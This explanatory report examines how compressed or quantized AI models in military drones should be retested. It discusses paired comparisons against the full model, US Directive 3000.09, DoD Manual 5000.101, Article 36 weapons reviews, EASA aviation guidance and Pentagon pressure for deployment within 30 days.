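*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the method on unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. On difficult maths and science questions, one service's versions of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 gave answers that differed measurably from the official ones. According to the paper, passing the test does not certify that a service is honest, because the test covers only the prompts the testers tried.

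A drone's model should be compared with the approved compressed model. Quantization changes a model's answers slightly, so a large enough test against the full model would nearly always find a difference, even a harmless one. Such a test also doesn't measure which model is better.

Many drone models always give the same output for the same input on the same chip and software, so a simpler check is enough for them. The team saves the approved model's outputs for a few thousand frames and compares them with the new outputs after each update. Any mismatch shows that something has changed, and the team can then run a paired test to see whether the change matters.

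### When is a quick screen enough?

A quick screen is good at catching broken conversions. A few hundred frames would have exposed the bad range calibration in the Tartu detector, or the Qualcomm software that ignored a model's scales. But a quick screen can't show that a compressed model is nearly as good as the original. With 300 cases and an 8% flip rate, the measured difference is uncertain by about 2.7 points either way, so the compressed model would fail an equivalence test with a 2-point margin even if it scored exactly the same as the original.

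A full comparison is practical for detectors, so there is little reason to stop at a screening test. At 15 milliseconds per image, a drone's computer can process 8,700 images in just over two minutes, and people would have to label fewer than 1,000 of them. The full comparison takes a few days of work, much less than building the drone.

Screening helps more when each test takes a lot of time or money, as with flights or long conversations that people have to grade. A team might compare 20 compressed versions on unlabeled footage, drop those whose outputs differed most from the full model's, and fly only the best two or three. For chat models, the team could add the refusal-wording screen or compare each 4-bit version with an 8-bit one.

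The final test needs cases that weren't used to choose the compressed version. Among 20 equally good versions, the one that scores highest on a given set of images probably did so partly by chance, and it will tend to score lower on new ones.

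## What must be retested under weapons rules and aviation standards?

A drone builder can choose to run all of these comparisons. A military may have to run some or all of them, depending on its rules for testing weapons and whether those rules treat a newly compressed model as a change to the weapon.

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has a directive on autonomous weapons, a manual on operational testing and two guidebooks on the tests that come before it. The directive and the manual bind the department's staff, but they are internal policy, so the department can revise them without a vote in Congress.

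### The US directive on autonomous weapons

The main policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023). It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further help once someone activates them, and semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets an operator has selected. A drone that steers itself over the last stretch towards a vehicle its pilot picked would normally be semi-autonomous. An unarmed scouting drone falls outside the directive, even if a gun crew acts on its detector's mistakes.

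Testers must examine the whole weapon, hardware and software together, in realistic conditions and against an enemy who adapts. The directive does not mention compression. A program that installs a compressed model therefore has to decide whether this is the kind of change that requires a new test or review. Four of the directive's processes could apply:

| Process | What starts it | Would a newly quantized model start it? |
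|---|---|---|
| More testing | "Any further changes to the system" after the first operational tests | Yes, but the amount of testing is open |
| New tests of the whole system | A change in how the weapon moves between operating states | Probably not |
| Legal review | A "modification" of the weapon | Arguably |
| New approval by senior officials | Algorithms that "substantially differ" from the approved ones | Probably not |

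The rule on further changes is the most useful for catching a bad conversion. It is worded broadly enough to cover a model rounded to fewer bits or rebuilt with a new compiler. But the testing only has to be "appropriate", and its stated purpose is to ensure that "critical safety features have not been degraded". The directive doesn't define these features, so they might not include a detector's recall, though they would surely include the code that handles an abort order.

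If quantization lowered the recall of a tank detector, a program could treat the loss as a performance problem rather than a safety problem. The directive's definition of failure supports that reading, because it concerns "reducing the probability and consequences of unintended engagements to acceptable levels", and a missed tank is not an unintended engagement.

The rule on operating states is easier to avoid by accident. Suppose a drone can search, track or attack. If engineers add a fourth state, or change which state can follow which, the department's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation can order more tests. Quantization does neither, but if it lowers every confidence score, the drone will start tracking later, or never. A tester who compared only the states and the permitted switches between them would miss this change.

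Apart from testing, most autonomous weapons need approval from three top officials before formal development and again before fielding. A modified version needs new approval only if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected countermeasures differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. The directive sets no numerical threshold for that difference. An 8-bit copy of an approved network hardly seems like a different algorithm, while a distilled student with a new architecture might. That distinction is partly sensible, since a student usually departs further from the original, but the quantized satellite ship detector kept its architecture and still missed far more ships. Semi-autonomous weapons and several kinds of defensive weapon don't need senior approval, but they still have to pass the tests.

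The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior approval in cases of "urgent military need", but the waiver clause doesn't cover the testing rules. Congress has required the department to report each waiver within 30 days, with the reason, the weapon and the expected duration, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws. But a program that decides its quantized model does not "substantially differ" from the approved one doesn't need a waiver, so Congress would not receive a waiver report.

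Outsiders can't check how often programs make that decision. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) says the department has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through the review.

The Department of Defense directive also requires tests before fielding to show that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behavior. For a small drone, reprogramming usually means retraining the full model, then compressing and compiling it again. Each correction therefore puts a new version of the model on the drone, and that version also needs testing.

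### The revision ordered in 2026

The directive was last updated in January 2023, according to a March 2026 review by the Congressional Research Service (2026). On 5 June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered a new version within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. The directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. As of early December 2026, the 2023 version seems to be the latest one available to the public, though the department may have finished a revision without releasing it.

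Senator Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days left enough time to study the risks to American troops, given the memorandum's aim of removing barriers to rapid deployment and adapting commercial or open-source AI. The first question in his letter was how the new directive would prevent friendly fire.

Two other parts of the White House memorandum are relevant to compression, though neither mentions it. One gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI, including methods for checking that a system still conforms after it enters service. These methods could define what counts as an adequate retest, but officials will publish them only "where appropriate", and some may be classified.

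The other requires contracts or similar means to stop suppliers from being able to "materially modify" an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. A supplier that switches a detector from 16 bits to 8 to fit a cheaper board might sincerely consider this a routine conversion. A contract could avoid a dispute over whether the change is material by listing requantization, pruning and recompilation as changes that need approval.

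### The manual that names compression

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) mentions compression. It sets procedures for operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, the trials that show whether a system works in realistic use. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation can approve exceptions for programs under that office's oversight.

The manual separates tests of the AI model on its own from tests of the model inside the weapon. The first kind "may include" checks on accuracy, bias, stability and resistance to attack. The second kind "must include" running the trained model on the planned hardware and software, or in another operational environment. At this point, evaluation "will consider potential effects of AI model compression or conversion, if applicable". Testers must then verify the model's behavior with operational test cases, which the manual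 also calls inference model verification.

This puts compression in the mandatory part, which goes further than the directive. But a duty to "consider" an effect is weak. The manual does not require a comparison with the full model, an equivalence margin or a minimum sample. A program could report that accuracy fell by half a point after quantization, judge this acceptable and arguably comply, without checking how many answers changed or which kinds of error became more common.

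A stricter tester could cite another part of the same Department of Defense manual to support a paired comparison. It lists *differential testing* among the techniques that testing should draw on. This technique compares the outputs of similar implementations and treats any inconsistency as a sign of a fault. A full model and its compressed version are similar implementations, although many of their differences will be harmless. The manual also directs testers to help write contracts that give them access to the developer's models, including the trained weights. Testers need the full model's weights or saved outputs to make the comparison.

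The rules require testers to keep an independent set of data that developers never see and that includes conditions unlike those in training. Developers therefore can't use that data to calibrate quantization ranges or choose between quantized versions. Compression tends to change more answers on unfamiliar inputs, so testers should look at the unusual cases first.

Under the manual, each program largely decides for itself when to retest. The program manager must write down the criteria that will trigger new operational tests after fielding, and the test strategy must include a plan for spotting changes to the design or environment that may require such tests. The manual's examples of how a system might evolve are new sensors, new data and new data feeds, so a manager who copied them would leave out a new bit width or compiler. A safer trigger would be any change to the compiled file or to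 the software that runs it.

The manual also does not apply to generative AI or reinforcement learning, though the department intends to add them when test procedures mature. It concentrates on *supervised learning*, in which a model learns from labeled examples, as most detectors do. It therefore covers a quantized YOLO detector but not a quantized vision-language model that plans a drone's mission. Directive 3000.09 still requires tests of a weapon that carries such a model, but it gives less detail than the manual on how to do them.

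### Advice for earlier tests

Engineers use *developmental testing*, which comes before operational testing, to find faults while they can still fix them cheaply. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) explains how to test datasets, the models trained on them and the systems that contain those models. It recommends that testers join a project early and supplement physical tests with formal proof.

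The guidebook says that AI systems are usually reconfigured so rapidly that testers struggle to generalize from any particular test. It also lists models' sensitivity to small input changes as one reason traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Compression adds to both difficulties, because each conversion creates another configuration and rounding changes the numbers inside the network even when the input stays the same.

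The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers complete systems that act in the physical world, throughout their life, including tests after the military has accepted them. It warns that software or AI whose workings testers can't inspect will have "unknown performance in untested scenarios". It also says that when no operator is in continuous control, responsibility for safety shifts from the user towards the designer, developer and tester. An engineer who chooses a range-calibration rule is therefore making a safety decision, perhaps without realizing it.

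The second guidebook states that it is not a directive. A program could ignore its advice without breaking any rule, but might have trouble justifying that decision to the officials who approve the weapon.

### Legal review of a modified weapon

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires each party to determine whether using a new weapon would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances". The duty applies while the state is studying, developing, acquiring or adopting the weapon. It binds Britain but not the United States, which never ratified the treaty. The United States requires weapons reviews under its own policy, including the part of Directive 3000.09 that covers modifications.

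An Article 36 review examines the weapon and how people will use it. Article 36 sets no test method and has no separate category for software. It also doesn't define when a modified weapon becomes "new". The International Committee of the Red Cross advises states to review weapons that they modify after an earlier review. A change that doesn't affect the weapon's lawful uses may need only a short check, but someone has to determine whether it affects them.

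A lawyer reviewing an autonomous weapon needs to know, among other things, whether it can tell military targets from civilians and civilian objects in the conditions where commanders will use it. Compressing the weapon's detector can make it label more civilian vehicles as military even when its accuracy stays the same. A lawyer who received only the uncompressed model's results, or only the compressed model's accuracy, could not tell how often the weapon would make that mistake.

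States don't have to publish their reviews, so there is no public record of how reviewers treat compression. Britain's Ministry of Defence also has internal rules on dependable military AI in JSP 936, published in November 2024. The first part is a directive for the ministry's own staff and covers AI systems throughout their life. The treaty requires Britain to carry out Article 36 reviews whether or not JSP 936 is in force.

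### Civil aviation checks the model twice

In a 2024 concept paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes between the *trained model* and the *inference model*. Engineers produce the inference model by converting and optimizing the trained model and building it into software for the aircraft's computer. A company seeking approval should verify both models, check that the conversion hasn't harmed the properties it verified earlier, and examine how differences between the training computer and the aircraft's computer could affect behavior.

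The American manual uses a similar term, inference model verification, but makes testing the model on its own optional. EASA's approach gives testers a result at each stage, so if the inference model fails, they can tell whether the fault was already in the trained model or appeared during conversion. The Tartu team found its bad range calibration this way.

EASA's concept paper is guidance rather than law, and the agency has no authority over military aircraft. The paper also covers only AI that assists people or works in a team with them. A drone that picks its own targets would fall outside that scope, so a military could use the paper's method but would have to extend it to cover such a drone.

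Two industry bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States, have worked on a joint standard for aviation products that use machine learning. It is called ED-324 and ARP6983 respectively, and was still a draft in early 2025. Such standards are voluntary in principle, but they become hard to avoid once a regulator accepts them as a way to show that a product meets the law, because a company that chooses another way has to persuade the regulator that it is just as good.

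A central idea in this work is *semantics preservation*, meaning that a model keeps its meaning when engineers move it to another computer. One proposed definition requires every property verified on the trained model to hold for the model on the target computer as well:

$$P(f_{\text{trained}}) \Rightarrow P(f_{\text{target}}) \quad \text{for every verified property } P$$

This is looser than requiring identical outputs, which almost no quantized model could achieve. It is also only as strict as the list of properties. Suppose the satellite team had set three requirements for its ship detector at a threshold of 0.30. The limits here are invented, but the results are the ones Goudemant and colleagues measured:

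| Property | Full model | 8-bit model | Preserved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision of at least 85% | 85.4% | 86.4% | Yes |
| Wrong type for at most 15% of the vessels found | 14.1% | 14.4% | Yes |
| Recall of at least 80% | 83.8% | 76.1% | No |

Under the first two requirements alone, the conversion would have counted as preserving the detector's semantics, even though the detector missed 127 more ships afterward. The definition also doesn't cover faults that nobody thought to rule out in the trained model. For example, the 8-bit detector's extra double labels would pass unless the team had already set a limit on them.

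For a weapon, the list would have to include error rates for each important class, behavior at the operating threshold and the response to an abort order. Most of these properties are statistical, so "holds" would mean that the compressed model passed a large enough test, and some chance of error would remain.

### Thirty days from release to deployment

Pentagon leaders are pressing for quick deployment while testers are asking for more evidence. A January 2026 strategy memo directs officials to arrange with AI suppliers so that the department can deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). The memo makes deployment within that window a primary criterion for buying models.

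Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth summarized the policy as "Speed wins" in remarks quoted by Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Officials must measure how quickly the department's leading AI projects deploy their products, and report at least monthly. Those projects include AI-powered swarms and general-purpose chat models for staff, according to the Department of War's *Release of the War Department's AI Acceleration Strategy*.

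The 30-day criterion fits office software better than drones. It concerns what suppliers make possible, and doesn't oblige a drone program to install every new release. But within 30 days, a program that wanted to keep up would have to obtain the weights, compress the model, choose the range-calibration data, compile the result for the drone's chip, fit it into the control software, and test it in the time left.

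For a detector, that might be enough, since a full paired comparison takes only a few days. Closed-loop tests of a model that steers take longer. If a simulated mission lasts ten minutes, 2,200 missions take about 15 days on one real-time simulator, or less than a day on 20. Real flights take the longest. At 20 a day, a team would finish 600 in a month, and even if none failed, the true failure rate could still be as high as about one in 200 flights.

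The testing load grows with the number of versions. Suppose three suppliers each release a model every two months. That makes 18 releases a year, or about one every 20 days, so each would arrive before the 30 days for the last one had run out. If the military put each model on three kinds of drone computer at two bit widths, it would have 108 fielded versions to check in a year. It could run automated comparisons on recorded footage for all of them, but it could not flight-test and legally review every one.

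A program can reduce retesting by skipping releases, or by using one type of computer and one bit width across its fleet. It can also match the test to the change, with a quick output check after a software update and a full set of tests for a new model. The Department of Defense manual encourages automation wherever possible and requires testing to keep pace with the model's development. But it has no procedures to automate for generative models, which are suppliers' most prominent public releases.

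The pressure is likely to increase. Hegseth is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone efforts together. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command is due to reach its first level of readiness by 1 October 2027, with a mission to "rapidly build and sustain" affordable unmanned systems. The near-term deadlines in the article cover the choice of a commander, careers in robotics and talks with Congress about the command's powers, but not testing. Existing test rules still apply, so the command won't necessarily neglect testing, but it will be working to a deadline.

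### Do whole-system tests already cover compression?

Testers who fly the production drone are testing the compressed model, along with its chip, camera and software, so many might reasonably ask why compression needs special treatment. A bad conversion will show up as missed targets even if nobody told them about it. They will also catch faults that comparing saved outputs could not reveal, such as an answer that arrives too late or a camera that shakes in flight.

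Commanders also need to know whether the drone works. Agreement between its model and a larger one on a desktop computer doesn't help them if both are wrong, and it matters little if the drone performs well on its own. On this view, the American rules are right to focus on the finished weapon, and a military that tests it doesn't need a separate rule for every engineering step that went into it.

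This is a good reason to always test the whole system, but a weaker reason to test only that. Flights are expensive, so testers sample few situations. Forty flights without a failure can rule out only failure rates above about 7%. A handful of flights would probably expose a detector whose score had halved, but not one that missed a few more ambulances in snow than before. In a paired comparison, testers can run thousands of recorded scenes through both versions overnight and use the results to decide where to fly the drone next.

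Testers may also have combined the full model's results with the compressed model's. Suppose engineers tested the full model on 50,000 images, and testers then flew the compressed version 40 times. The final report would probably use both sets of results, and the Department of Defense manual encourages testers to make the most of all relevant data, including the contractor's. Combining them is good practice only if someone has checked that the 50,000 results still apply after compression, because otherwise most of the evidence is about a model that isn't on the drone.

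The argument also weakens over time, because a whole-system test covers only the model that flew that day, and a later update can replace it. With a remote-update platform like Scaleout's, a drone could pass its trials in March and fly a different model in April. Under Directive 3000.09, an American program would have to give that update "appropriate" testing. If the update changed only the bit width, the program could keep its senior approval and judge that a short test was enough, and people outside the program might not know.
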